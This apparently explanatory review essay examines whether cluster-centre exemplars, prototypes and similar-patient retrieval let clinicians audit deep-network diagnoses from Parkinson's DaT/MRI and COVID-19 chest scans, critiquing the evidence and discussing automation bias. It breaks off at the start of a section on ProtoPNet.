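# Cluster-centre exemplars as explanations of deep-network medical diagnoses, and whether clinicians can audit predictions with them

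## How a network reads a scan, and what auditing its diagnosis means

Deep neural networks are programs that learn to classify images from labelled examples. In medicine they produce diagnoses from X-rays, mammograms, brain scans and tissue slides. The doctor receives a diagnosis, often with a probability, but no reasons that a second person could check. Several groups of researchers have proposed offering past cases as reasons. The clinician compares the new patient's scan with a scan from the training data that represents the group the patient falls into, sometimes with a colleague's notes on the earlier case. Researchers disagree about whether this comparison reflects what the network computed, and whether it helps a clinician tell the network's right diagnoses from its wrong ones.

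### From image to diagnosis

A computer stores a scan as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. Most networks for medical images are convolutional, which means that their early layers slide small templates across the grid. According to *The role of artificial intelligence in the management of liver diseases*, a patch that matches the template yields a high positive value, and a patch that does not match yields a low value or zero. The results form a new grid that maps where the pattern occurs. Pooling layers shrink these maps, and later layers apply their templates to the shrunken maps instead of the image. *A deep learning framework for identifying Alzheimer's disease using fMRI-based brain network* states that layers near the input respond mostly to edges and textures, and deeper layers to shapes and structural components. The templates are learned during training,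 which adjusts them in small steps until the network's predictions on the training scans agree with the labels.

In a late layer, just before its diagnosis, a trained network computes a single list of numbers for the scan, called the scan's latent representation. This list can be short. In the Parkinson's system of *Deep Transparent Prediction through Latent Representation Analysis* (2020), it has 32 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 32-dimensional space. The distance between two scans is then the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

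*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes the usual network design as a function that turns an image x into features h(x), followed by a linear classifier. For each possible diagnosis c, the classifier has a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c, which it uses to compute the score w_c · h(x) + b_c. It outputs the diagnosis with the highest score.

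This is why nearby latent representations tend to receive the same diagnosis. With two possible diagnoses, the result depends only on the gap between their scores, and a move of length d in the latent space can change that gap by at most d times the length of w₁ − w₂. Close neighbours can therefore receive different diagnoses only near the boundary between the two, where the gap is close to zero. Patients near that boundary are the ones for whom a doctor would most like help.

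Training seems to strengthen the effect. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three designs on seven standard image collections, and kept training them long after they had almost stopped making errors on the training images. The latent representations of each class drew together around the class average, and the classifier came to behave as if it picked the nearest class average. They called this neural collapse. Their images showed digits, clothes, animals and everyday objects, not scans. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) adds that the deepest features usually tighten without collapsing exactly. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) still uses the geometry, with the classifier's weights in place of the class averages. Neural collapse makes the nearest centre a reasonable guess at the network's diagnosis, but a network that collapsed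 completely would place every patient with the disease at the same point, leaving no difference between early and late disease.

### Clusters and their centres

Since real networks stop short of that, patients with one diagnosis may still fall into several loose groups. k-means clustering is a standard way to find them, and *Predicting Parkinson's Disease using Latent Information extracted from Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies a version of it to latent representations. The user chooses k, the number of clusters, and the procedure starts from k centres, often points picked at random from the data. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats both steps until no point changes cluster. The goal is to minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its own centre, and no round can increase that sum.

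Suppose, for simplicity, that a latent representation is a single number and that six training scans have the values 1, 2, 4, 9, 10 and 12. With k = 2 and starting centres of 1 and 2, only the scan at 1 belongs to the lower centre at first, and the other five average 7.4. In the next round, the scans at 2 and 4 are closer to 1 than to 7.4, so they join the lower cluster. The centres move to 2.33 and 10.33, no scan changes cluster after that, and the procedure ends. It always ends, but not always at the best grouping, so users commonly run it from several starting points. It doesn't use the diagnoses, so someone has to label the clusters afterwards.

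Nearest-centre classification gives a new scan the label of the closest cluster centre, however far away that centre is. A new patient at 6 lies 3.67 from the lower centre and 4.33 from the upper one, so the patient gets the lower cluster's label. But this patient is more than twice as far from the lower centre as any training scan in that cluster.

### Exemplars, prototypes, similar patients and heatmaps

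A cluster centre is an average, a point in the network's space that need not match any patient. In the example, no training scan has the value 2.33. A clinician can instead look at an exemplar, a real training scan that stands for the cluster. The scan at 2 is the most natural choice here. An annotation is whatever a clinician has written about the exemplar, such as the stage of disease or the visible findings. The centre may determine the label, but the exemplar only illustrates it, so a developer could replace the exemplar with another scan from the same cluster without changing any diagnosis.

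A prototype, by contrast, is a reference vector that a network learns during training, usually tied to part of a training image. The network computes its diagnosis from the new scan's similarity to its prototypes. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, describe the output as a weighted combination of those similarities. Removing a prototype may therefore change some diagnoses. Bektaş and Gönen would prefer prototypes that correspond to real patients, so that the doctor can open the patient's record.

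The similar-patients method searches the training set for the scans closest to each new scan. For the patient at 6, the closest is the scan at 4, followed by the scan at 9, which is in the other cluster. A clinician shown two neighbours with different diagnoses would see that the case is doubtful. The exemplar at 2 would not reveal this, because it is the same for this patient as for a textbook one. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) recommend checking the labels of the nearest training cases. They also warn that such methods depend on the quality of the latent space. If the network has learned to group scans by scanner, the "similar" patients will be people scanned on the same machine.

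All of these are case-based explanations, since they justify a prediction by showing other cases. A heatmap instead marks the regions of the patient's own scan that most influenced the prediction. Software produces it either by calculating how sensitive the network's score is to each point or by covering regions in turn and recording how the score changes. Heatmaps can expose a network that responds to pen marks or folds in the tissue. But as Innani and colleagues put it, they show where a model looked, not whether it reasoned correctly. For example, a heatmap could highlight a tumour whether the network classified it as benign or malignant.

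Comparison with past cases appeals to clinicians because they already work that way. Innani and colleagues observe that a pathologist faced with an ambiguous slide thinks of familiar reference cases, and Bektaş and Gönen similarly note that doctors recall prototypical patients. An exemplar with notes also describes a case in clinical terms, which a coloured overlay does not. This familiarity is a reason to expect that clinicians will like the method, but a weaker reason to expect that they will catch more errors with it.

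### Two rates, and why accuracy hides them

Auditing a prediction means judging whether one of the network's diagnoses is correct, and accepting or rejecting it accordingly. Two rates measure how well a clinician does this: the share of the network's wrong predictions they reject, and the share of its correct predictions they accept. Both rates are needed, because a clinician could score perfectly on the first by rejecting every prediction, or on the second by accepting every prediction.

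Experiments more often report accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice, 16 of which reported accuracy. For example, on 100 scans with a yes-or-no diagnosis, the network might be right on 90, while the clinician alone would be right on 75.

| What the clinician does with the network's verdicts | Wrong verdicts rejected (of 10) | Right verdicts accepted (of 90) | Final accuracy |
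|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every one | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| Rejects a few, with some skill | 6 | 84 | 90% |
| Rejects many | 8 | 72 | 80% |

The clinician who accepts everything gains 15 points over working alone and catches no error. The one who catches six errors in ten reaches the same total, and the one who catches the most has the lowest accuracy in the table. If p is the network's accuracy, a the share of right verdicts accepted and r the share of wrong verdicts rejected, then final accuracy is p·a + (1 − p)·r. At p = 0.9 the first term has nine times the weight of the second. A clinician who catches half of the ten errors must wrongly reject fewer than five of the ninety right verdicts merely to do better than the network by itself. (With more than two possible diagnoses it is harder still, because a clinician can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong answer.)

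Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that accuracy can also rise without any gain in judgement. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and a clinician accepts 80 per cent of its verdicts at random and reverses the rest, the clinician's expected accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent. An explanation that only makes the clinician agree every time raises that to 90 per cent.

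AI feedback can raise readers' average accuracy while lowering it on the cases the AI gets wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which participants received heatmaps and a yes-or-no verdict. The students' accuracy rose by 4.4 points overall, which combined a 13.0-point rise where the AI was correct with a 9.6-point fall where it was incorrect.

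### Over-reliance, automation bias and trust

Over-reliance is following the model when it is worse than one's own judgement, under-reliance is ignoring it when it is better, and appropriate reliance avoids both. Studies measure over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional measure that counts any acceptance of wrong advice, while *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the cases in which the person began with the right answer and gave it up. Suppose the clinician in the example, working alone, would have been right on six of the ten cases the network got wrong. If the clinician accepts the network's answer in all ten, that is ten instances of over-reliance by the traditional measure and six by the stricter one, which is closer to the plain meaning of the word.

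Much of this behaviour comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Research on aviation described it first. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises what may be the starkest medical test, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The "AI" was simulated, so these numbers do not carry over to any product in use, but they are a reason not to assume that an expert looking at the scan will notice the error.

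Dermatologists in another experiment made the opposite error, rejecting too much good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify skin lesions, first alone and then with advice. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they changed it in only 139 of 1,384. Their accuracy rose by 1 per cent with the advice. They probably resisted bad advice mostly because they were reluctant to take any advice, not because they were good at auditing it.

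Clinicians' reported trust in a system also doesn't establish whether they can audit its predictions. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot mostly with nurses, participants reported less trust on average in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. This gap between trust and acceptance matters for exemplars because *Deep Transparent Prediction through Latent Representation Analysis* offers them in the hope that experts will decide for themselves whether to trust a diagnosis.

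Auditing the whole model is a separate task. It checks, over many patients, whether accuracy holds up at another hospital, whether the stated probabilities match how often the diagnoses are correct, and whether the model performs worse for one group of patients. Bektaş and Gönen ask for tests on outside data and measures of uncertainty for these reasons. Such an audit can show that a network is right on 90 scans in 100, and perhaps that most of its errors involve one type of scanner, but not whether it is wrong about the scan a doctor is looking at. A doctor who judges single predictions well may still miss a systematic fault for years, because the cases arrive one at a time.

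There are roughly four views on case-based explanation. Researchers who cluster the latent representations of an already trained network think an annotated exemplar gives the expert enough to judge the diagnosis. Advocates of prototype networks distrust explanations added after training and want the network to reach its diagnosis by comparing the scan with cases. Others would show the clinician similar patients, before or alongside the model's diagnosis, and let the clinician weigh the evidence. Sceptics would put the effort into validating the model instead. Innani and colleagues cite Ghassemi and colleagues for the argument that current methods offer false hope at the level of the individual patient, and note that a panel of 37 experts rated explainability as recommended, not mandatory. Experiments could settle much of this disagreement by testing whether the displayed case reflects the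 computation that produced the prediction (its faithfulness), whether clinicians who see it reject more wrong diagnoses without rejecting more right ones, and whether clusters reveal faults in the model that ordinary validation would miss.

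## The case for annotated cluster centres

In 2019 computer scientists in Athens and Lincoln proposed that doctors could judge a network's diagnosis by looking at the annotated scan at the centre of the patient's cluster. Ilianna Kollia, Andreas-Georgios Stafylopatis and Stefanos Kollias introduced the method for Parkinson's disease in *Predicting Parkinson's Disease using Latent Information extracted from Deep Neural Networks*. Wingate, Kollia and colleagues (2019) extended it to a second collection of scans in *A Unified Deep Learning Approach for Prediction of Parkinson's Disease*, and Dimitrios Kollias and colleagues applied it to COVID-19 in *Deep Transparent Prediction through Latent Representation Analysis*. Neurologists at the Georgios Gennimatas hospital in Athens supplied the first set of scans and helped annotate the centres.

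The group complained that deep networks give no reasons for a diagnosis and adapt poorly to a new hospital, because retraining on new scans tends to erase what they learned from the old ones. Cluster centres seemed likely to help with both problems. A handful of centres summarises tens of thousands of training inputs, so an expert can examine every centre, and a developer can carry them over from one network to the next.

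### From scans to centres

The Parkinson's system uses magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and DaT scans. MRI shows the structure of the brain, including the caudate and lentiform nuclei, which help control movement and can shrink in Parkinson's disease. A DaT scan shows the brain's dopamine system. The patient receives a radioactive tracer, ioflupane, which binds to the proteins that nerve cells use to reabsorb dopamine, and a camera records where the tracer collects. Parkinson's disease destroys these nerve cells, so the signal weakens.

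Doctors already have rules for reading DaT scans, and Wingate and colleagues summarise them in a later version of their paper. A normal scan shows two symmetrical bright shapes like commas or crescents. In an abnormal scan, one or both shapes have shrunk to a round or oval spot, or the signal barely stands out from the surrounding tissue. The network also gets most of its information from the DaT scan. Earlier networks from the same group reached 94 per cent accuracy with DaT scans alone, about 70 per cent with MRI alone and 98 per cent with both.

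Each input consists of one DaT scan and three consecutive MRI slices, since a single slice gives little information about volume. The images pass through ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network already trained on everyday photographs, and then through a layer of 1,500 units. Two recurrent layers of 128 units each, a type suited to sequences, then process the succession of MRI slices. The output is a number between 0 (non-patient) and 1 (patient).

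After training, Kollia and colleagues take the 128 outputs of the last recurrent layer as the latent representation r of each training input. They then run k-means++, which looks for the clusters that minimise

Σᵢ Σ_(r in cluster i) ‖r − μᵢ‖²

where μᵢ is the centre of cluster i. The procedure is ordinary k-means with a better start: it picks the first centre at random and favours points far from the existing centres for each later one. Every cluster takes the label that is most common among its training inputs. Clinicians look at the images that correspond to each centre and annotate them.

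The system gives a new patient the diagnosis of the nearest cluster centre and shows the doctor the patient's DaT scan beside the exemplar's scan and annotation. The calculation is trivial for a computer, and a doctor who accepts the 128 numbers as a fair description of the scan can follow it without knowing how the network works.

Kollia and colleagues do not state explicitly how they chose a real scan to represent each centre. The obvious choice is the training input closest to it, but many training inputs combine scans from different people. To enlarge the training set, the group combined MRI triplets with DaT scans from anyone in the same category, patient or non-patient. In the test set, they combined images only within one person. If they chose exemplars from the enlarged set, an exemplar could consist of one patient's MRI and another patient's DaT scan. That may do little harm while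 the doctor compares only DaT scans, but an annotation covering both images would treat two people's scans as one patient's.

### Two labels, five centres

Kollia and colleagues used a database of 41,528 MRI images and 925 DaT scans from 55 patients with Parkinson's disease and 23 people without it. (Wingate and colleagues give the same numbers of images but count 50 patients and 25 others.) Kollia and colleagues made 66,176 training inputs from the database. Their network reached 98 per cent accuracy on 1,130 test inputs, and the clustering produced five centres.

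| Centre | Label | Clinicians' annotation | Share of training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-patient | Typical non-patient | 4.3% |
| 2 | Non-patient | Non-patient with some findings that seem pathological | 38.4% |
| 3 | Patient | Early Parkinson's, stage 1 to 2 | 27.6% |
| 4 | Patient | Typical Parkinson's, stage 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 | Patient | Advanced Parkinson's, stage 3 | 27.4% |

The best evidence for the proposal is that clinicians saw three stages of disease in the exemplars of the patient clusters, even though the network learned from only two labels. This is plausible because a network that learns to detect a fading DaT signal will probably also encode how far it has faded. A doctor who receives "patient, similar to this stage 3 case" can check more than one who receives only "patient", since a scan that looks far milder than the exemplar would be a reason for doubt.

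However, the claim about stages is based on a reading of one exemplar per cluster. Kollia and colleagues describe the clusters as almost perfectly pure, but that refers to the two labels, patient and non-patient. They don't report whether the other patients in cluster 3 were also in stage 1 or 2, although they could have checked this against the clinical records of 55 patients. They also don't report how many clinicians annotated the exemplars or how well those clinicians agreed. Wingate and colleagues say they chose five clusters because that number gave the best precision on validation data, which reflects how well the clusters separated patients from non-patients, not how well they separated stages.

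The cluster sizes are also strange. The two clusters the clinicians called typical are the smallest, and about 90 per cent of the non-patient inputs belong to cluster 2, whose exemplar looks partly abnormal. Wingate and colleagues also found this remarkable, because the exemplar's DaT scan departs from the usual reading rules. One explanation is that the exemplar represents its cluster poorly. Another is that the non-patients were not healthy. The 2019 version of the paper describes them as people with "Parkinson-related syndromes", but the later version omits the phrase. If the description is right, the network was distinguishing Parkinson's disease from conditions that resemble it, which is harder than distinguishing patients from healthy people and more useful to a neurologist.

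Kollia and colleagues draw an encouraging conclusion from the same numbers. Two thirds of the inputs fall in clusters 2 and 3, close to the border between the two labels, and these are the people whose diagnoses doctors hesitate over. An exemplar that helped with them would be very useful. But the comparison is hardest to interpret in cluster 2, as the test results show.

### The six people in the test set

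All 1,130 test inputs came from six people, none of whom was in the training set. Kollia and colleagues report how many of each person's inputs fell in each cluster.

| Person | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Cluster 5 | In a wrong-class cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-patient 1 | 44 | 398 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 442 |
| Non-patient 2 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 100 |
| Patient 1 | 3 | 7 | 94 | 8 | 8 | 10 of 120 |
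| Patient 2 | 1 | 7 | 139 | 17 | 20 | 8 of 184 |
| Patient 3 | 3 | 0 | 145 | 18 | 38 | 3 of 204 |
| Patient 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 72 | 0 of 80 |

Nearest-centre classification therefore got 21 inputs wrong, an accuracy of 98.1 per cent, which matches the network's. All 21 errors were missed disease, and 10 of them came from Patient 1, whose error rate was 8.3 per cent. Non-patient 1 supplied 39 per cent of all the inputs, all classified correctly. Without that person, the accuracy would have been 96.9 per cent.

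A doctor diagnoses people, though, and by majority vote the system was right about all six. Six people are too few to establish much. A system that was right about only 60 per cent of people would still get all six right about once in twenty attempts. Wingate and colleagues say they used tenfold cross-validation, which rotates the data so that each part serves once for testing, in all their experiments, but their table contains the same six people with the same counts. Results for everyone in the database would be much stronger evidence.

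In the table, inputs from Patient 1 fell in all five clusters, as did inputs from Patient 2. The doctor could have seen a typical non-patient, a borderline non-patient or any of three stages of Parkinson's disease, depending on which of Patient 1's images a technician fed in. Kollia and colleagues don't give a rule for turning many inputs into one exemplar. They say only that the large majority of correct classifications would draw the expert's attention to the patient. Showing the doctor the whole row might work better than showing the winning exemplar, because a row of 3, 7, 94, 8 and 8 indicates a less certain case than a row of 0, 0, 0, 8 and 72.

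Of the 21 errors, seven fell in cluster 1, whose exemplar is a typical non-patient scan. A doctor who saw its clear commas beside a patient's shrunken ones would have good reason to reject the diagnosis. The other 14 fell in cluster 2, whose exemplar looks partly abnormal but is annotated as coming from someone without Parkinson's disease. A doctor who noticed something suspicious in the patient's scan could see something similar in the exemplar and might dismiss a justified doubt. Kollia and colleagues add that signs of disease were less evident in the misclassified inputs, which would make even the seven errors in cluster 1 harder to spot.

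### Keeping the centres when the network is retrained

A hospital that collects new scans will want to retrain its network on them. Retraining changes the network's weights, which changes the latent representation of every scan, so the old centres and their annotations may no longer fit. This is one form of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network adapts to new data.

To prevent it, Kollia and colleagues add the five inputs that correspond to the centres to the new training data. They then minimise

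E = E_new + λ · E_old

where E_new counts errors on the new data, E_old counts errors on the old data and λ sets the balance between them. They also impose a condition: the retrained network must give the right answer for every new input and for all five exemplars. If the weights change only slightly, the output changes almost in proportion, and the condition becomes a set of linear equations,

v = V · ΔW

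where ΔW contains the changes in the weights, V depends on the original network, and v lists the gaps between the right answers and the original network's outputs. The network has more weights than there are equations, so many solutions exist, and the procedure takes the one that changes the weights least.

The condition requires each exemplar to keep its label, patient or non-patient, but not to stay near its centre. A stage 2 exemplar could move towards the stage 3 cases and still satisfy the condition, because both count as patients. Only the preference for small changes keeps it near its centre.

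Kollia and colleagues moved three of the six test subjects into the retraining data, which gave 488 inputs plus the five exemplars. The retrained network classified all 493 correctly. On the remaining three people, accuracy rose from 98.44 to 98.91 per cent, or from 10 errors in 642 inputs to seven. All the improvement came from Patient 1, and three inputs from one person are very weak evidence of better accuracy. The stability of the clusters is more encouraging. Patient 4 had 72 inputs in the stage 3 cluster before retraining and 73 afterwards, and Non-patient 1's count in cluster 2 went from 398 to 401. The annotations still seemed to apply in this small test, but the new data came from the same hospital as the old, so little drift was likely.

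### Using the centres without a DaT scanner

Many hospitals have an MRI scanner but cannot make DaT scans. Kollia and colleagues trained a network on MRI triplets alone, but it was right on only 70.6 per cent of the test inputs. They tried to improve it by using as targets the centres from the better network, which was trained on both kinds of image, so that the MRI-only network would learn to place each scan where the better one might have.

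The training error has two parts. The first, E₁, is the usual one: the average squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. The second depends on the squared distance from the latent representation r′(j) of input j to each centre u(i):

G(i, j) = ‖u(i) − r′(j)‖²

E₂ = the average over all i and j of (z(i, j) − [1 − f(G(i, j))])²

E = η · E₁ + (1 − η) · E₂

Here z(i, j) is 1 for the centre closest to the input and 0 for the other four. The softmax function f turns the five distances into positive numbers that add up to 1, with the largest number for the farthest centre. Subtracting from 1 reverses the order, so E₂ falls as the input moves towards its chosen centre and away from the others. Kollia and colleagues report results for η = 0.5, which weights the two parts equally.

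The aim is for each scan to approach a centre with the right label, but the formula selects the closest centre whatever its label. If a non-patient's scan starts out nearest to a patient centre, E₂ pulls it towards that centre, and only E₁ pulls it back. This may happen often at first, because a newly trained MRI-only network will not necessarily arrange its 128 numbers as the other network did.

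Even so, accuracy rose to 81.1 per cent. The number of correct inputs rose from 798 to 916, and 104 of the 118 gained came from the two non-patients, whom the MRI-only network had tended to classify as patients. Non-patient 2 improved from 18 correct inputs in 100 to 54. (Wingate and colleagues report the first figure as 25.5 per cent, but it is 18 per cent by the counts in their table.) By majority vote, the system went from classifying five of the six people correctly to classifying all six correctly, though Non-patient 2 only narrowly.

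The centres worked less well as explanations here. When the network had both kinds of image, 72 of Patient 4's 80 inputs fell in the stage 3 cluster. With MRI alone and the new training error, 35 fell in that cluster and 31 in the early-stage cluster. The label was still right for 71 of the 80, but the doctor would often have seen an exemplar from the wrong stage. The annotations would also be hard to use at a hospital without a DaT scanner, because the clinicians based them mainly on DaT scans and the doctor would have no such scan of the new patient to compare with the exemplar's.

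### Merging centres from two hospitals

Scans from different hospitals may differ in colour, size and number, and a network trained at one hospital often fails at another. Wingate and colleagues wanted a system that would work both on the Athens scans and on those from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI), a large research study. They kept 609 PPMI participants, with 1,481 DaT scans, which were in greyscale, while the Athens scans were in colour.

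They passed the PPMI images through the unchanged Athens network, which gave 128 numbers for each input, and trained a second, smaller network on these numbers to tell PPMI patients from non-patients. They then clustered the 32 outputs of the second network's last layer before the diagnosis, which gave five more centres, three for non-patients and two for patients. They thought two were enough for patients because most PPMI patients are in the early stages. With the Athens centres, this made ten, and a new patient from either source would take the label of the closest centre.

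The second network classified 99.76 per cent of the PPMI inputs correctly, against 96 to 97 per cent for networks trained directly on the images. The 99.76 per cent total appears to include training inputs, but the test results were nearly the same, at 99.61 per cent for patients and 99.9 per cent for non-patients. PPMI is a favourable dataset for testing a network that classifies DaT scans, because the study puts people with a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease and a normal DaT scan in a separate category. Among the remaining patients, the label and the scan therefore agree almost by design.

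*Deep Transparent Prediction through Latent Representation Analysis* gives inconsistent sizes for its PPMI data. Dimitrios Kollias and colleagues report a total of 7,700 inputs, but their training, validation and test sets contain 6,656, 1,584 and 2,028, which makes 10,268. Wingate and colleagues explain most of the difference. They added slightly noisy copies of non-patient inputs to balance the two categories, which raised the total to 10,240. The remaining difference of 28 inputs is trivial. More importantly, the test set probably contains noisy copies too, because it was meant to be a fifth of the data but is over a quarter the size of the original 7,700 inputs. The test accuracy would then be based on fewer than 2,028 distinct cases.

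A deeper problem with the merging is that distances between the two sets of centres have no clear meaning. The Athens centres have 128 numbers each and the PPMI centres have 32, so Wingate and colleagues shortened the Athens centres to 32 with principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along the directions in which it varies most and drops the others. Accuracy on the Athens scans remained at 97.92 per cent. But two lists of 32 numbers are comparable only if each position means the same thing in both. Here one list summarises the first network's output and the other comes from the second network, and the group describes no step that would align them. It reports that performance was unchanged when each set of centres was applied separately to its own data. That supports keeping two sets of centres for two hospitals, but hardly shows that a patient can safely be matched against all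 ten.

Wingate and colleagues also suggest a procedure for patients who resemble nobody in the training data. If the network's output is close to 0.5 and the latent representation lies far from every centre, a medical expert should annotate the case, and the developer can add a new centre for it without retraining the network. This is sensible, since nearest-centre classification otherwise gives every scan a label and an exemplar, however unusual the scan is. But they don't specify a distance threshold, and they didn't test the rule. Adding a centre would also affect later patients, because any who lay closer to it than to the old centres would be assigned to it, including some whom the old centres would have classified correctly.

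### The COVID-19 results

Dimitrios Kollias and colleagues tried the method on chest computed tomography (CT) images, using a public collection of 349 images from people with COVID-19 and 397 from people without it. Its creators took the positive images from figures in preprints and the negative ones from other medical databases. Authors tend to choose clear examples for their figures, and because the two groups of images came from different sources, a network might learn to recognise the source instead of the disease. The number of patients is also uncertain. Kollias and colleagues count 143 people with COVID-19, while Giuste, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods in Combating Pandemics*, list what seems to be the same collection as 349 images from 216 patients.

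The measure was the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive diagnoses that are correct with the share of true cases that the system finds. The creators of the collection had reached 0.78 with EfficientNet-b0, a compact network. Dimitrios Kollias and colleagues reached 0.842 with the same network by assigning each image to the nearest of five centres.

The comparison cannot show that the centres produced the gain, because the group also made two other changes, either of which could have raised the score. It added a layer of 32 units to the network, and it varied the training images by flipping them vertically and horizontally, whereas the earlier team had used cropping, horizontal flips and changes of contrast and brightness. The group did not report how well the modified network did with its own output, which it needed to do to isolate the effect of the centres.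 The gap amounts to perhaps a dozen of the 203 test images. A much larger network, trained with additional lung images, had already reached 0.85 without centres.

The chest X-ray experiment was somewhat cleaner because the group kept the earlier network and its image variations, and added only the layer of 32 units and the clustering. They reported a rise in F1 from 0.93 to 0.96. But only 14 of the 1,854 test images showed COVID-19, and the rest showed pneumonia or normal lungs, so the result mostly measures how well the system separates those two.

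The COVID-19 work adds less to the explanations than the Parkinson's work does. The paper prints the images at the cluster centres but reports no annotations by clinicians and no finding comparable to the stages of Parkinson's disease. A doctor would see a labelled lung image and have to work out alone what the new patient's lung was supposed to have in common with it.

### What the expert would have to decide

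Dimitrios Kollias and colleagues' central claim is that the exemplar indicates what kind of data the system used for its prediction, so that the medical expert and the patient could "decide by themselves whether to trust, or not, the suggested decision". The doctor keeps the authority to decide. Five exemplars are also few enough for a hospital to discuss each one and agree on its annotation.

The claim assumes that the exemplar reflects the basis of the diagnosis. This is more plausible when the diagnosis comes from the nearest centre than when it comes from the network's own output, since the two can disagree. The claim also assumes that clinicians can tell from the comparison when the system is wrong. The papers from 2019 and 2020 measure how often the system is right, and the clinicians in them annotate exemplars, but none describes an experiment in which clinicians received new patients'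 scans with the system's diagnoses and decided which to accept.

The Parkinson's test set could not have supported such an experiment anyway. The full system diagnosed all six people correctly by majority vote, so there was no wrong diagnosis of a person for a doctor to reject. A useful test would need many more patients, enough of them misdiagnosed, and a comparison group of doctors who saw the diagnosis without the exemplar. It would also have to count the correct diagnoses that doctors rejected, because an exemplar that looks different from the patient could make doctors distrust a correct diagnosis.

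Giuste and colleagues, who reviewed 151 papers on explainable AI for COVID-19, say a clinical system should perform well, earn its users' trust and change what they do. The cluster-centre papers provide evidence only on performance.

The group presented the approach again in a conference volume paper, *Transparent Adaptation in Deep Medical Image Diagnosis* (Kollias, Vlaxos and colleagues, 2021), which combines clustering-style summaries of trained networks with adaptation to new datasets. In the abstract, they stress accurate, unified prediction. Members of the group then turned to larger collections of chest CT scans and to public competitions. Stefanos Kollias opened IEEE ICASSP's *AI-enabled Medical Image Analysis Workshop and Covid-19 Diagnosis Competition* (2023), and teams in a related 2026 challenge had to detect COVID-19 in scans from four hospitals.

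*A Heterogeneous Ensemble for Multi-Center COVID-19 Classification from Chest CT Scans* (Nilay, Thapar and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to that challenge. The organisers score each team by its F1 averaged over the four hospitals, so explaining its diagnoses does not raise a team's score. The entry combined nine models and scored 0.928. Setting a separate decision threshold for each hospital had added 0.14, which suggests that the same model output can mean quite different things at different hospitals, and that cluster centres from one hospital may therefore mislead at another.

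Later attempts to deploy such systems may have included a test on clinicians. *Clinical Priors Guided Lung Disease Detection in 3D CT Scans* (Lu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper on deploying a COVID-19 CT system by Gerogiannis and colleagues, including Dimitrios and Stefanos Kollias. But deployment alone would not show whether clinicians can audit predictions with exemplars, because doctors could use a system every day, and like its exemplars, without anyone recording how often they rejected its wrong diagnoses.

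## The case for networks that classify by comparison with prototypes

The cluster-centre method starts from a finished network and looks for cases that might explain its diagnoses. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, instead wants developers to build the comparison with cases into the network, so that the comparison produces the diagnosis. She set out the general argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), and she and her colleagues built ProtoPNet, the best-known network of this kind.

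### Why an explanation added afterwards may mislead

Rudin mainly criticises explanations that come from a second, simpler model built to imitate the first. She writes that such explanations "must be wrong". If one reproduced everything the original model computes, it would be the original model, and nobody would need both. So the two must differ somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. If the explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, a doctor cannot tell whether a given patient is among the other 10 per cent.

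An explanation could match all of a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model made them. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, models that predict re-arrest usually rely on age and criminal record but not on race. Both factors correlate with race in the data she has studied, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions closely even when the model doesn't use race. An exemplar could mislead in a similar way. A doctor who sees a shrunken shape in both the patient's DaT scan and the exemplar will assume that the network grouped them for that reason, but it may have responded to something else that tends to accompany the shrinkage.

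The argument applies only partly to cluster centres. In the Parkinson's system, comparison with the centres does produce the diagnosis, which is the label of the nearest one, but the scan that the doctor looks at is not the centre itself. "Must be wrong" is also too strong for explanations that aren't offered as a full account of the network. It can be true that a certain training scan is the closest one, even though saying so doesn't reproduce the network. Such an explanation is still incomplete, and a doctor can draw a wrong conclusion from it.

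Rudin denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, which is the usual objection to her argument. On tables of meaningful measurements, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. She adds that a limited dataset usually allows many different models of nearly the same accuracy, and that a large collection of them probably includes an interpretable one. Even if such a model exists, a developer may not find it, and Rudin admits that the search can take a lot of computation and expert time. She still thinks the search is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, and suggests that regulators could forbid black boxes for some of these decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

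Images are the hardest case for her, because deep networks have a large advantage there and a single pixel has no meaning a person could check. She proposes copying the way experts explain images to each other, which is to point at a part and say what it resembles.

### How ProtoPNet reaches a diagnosis

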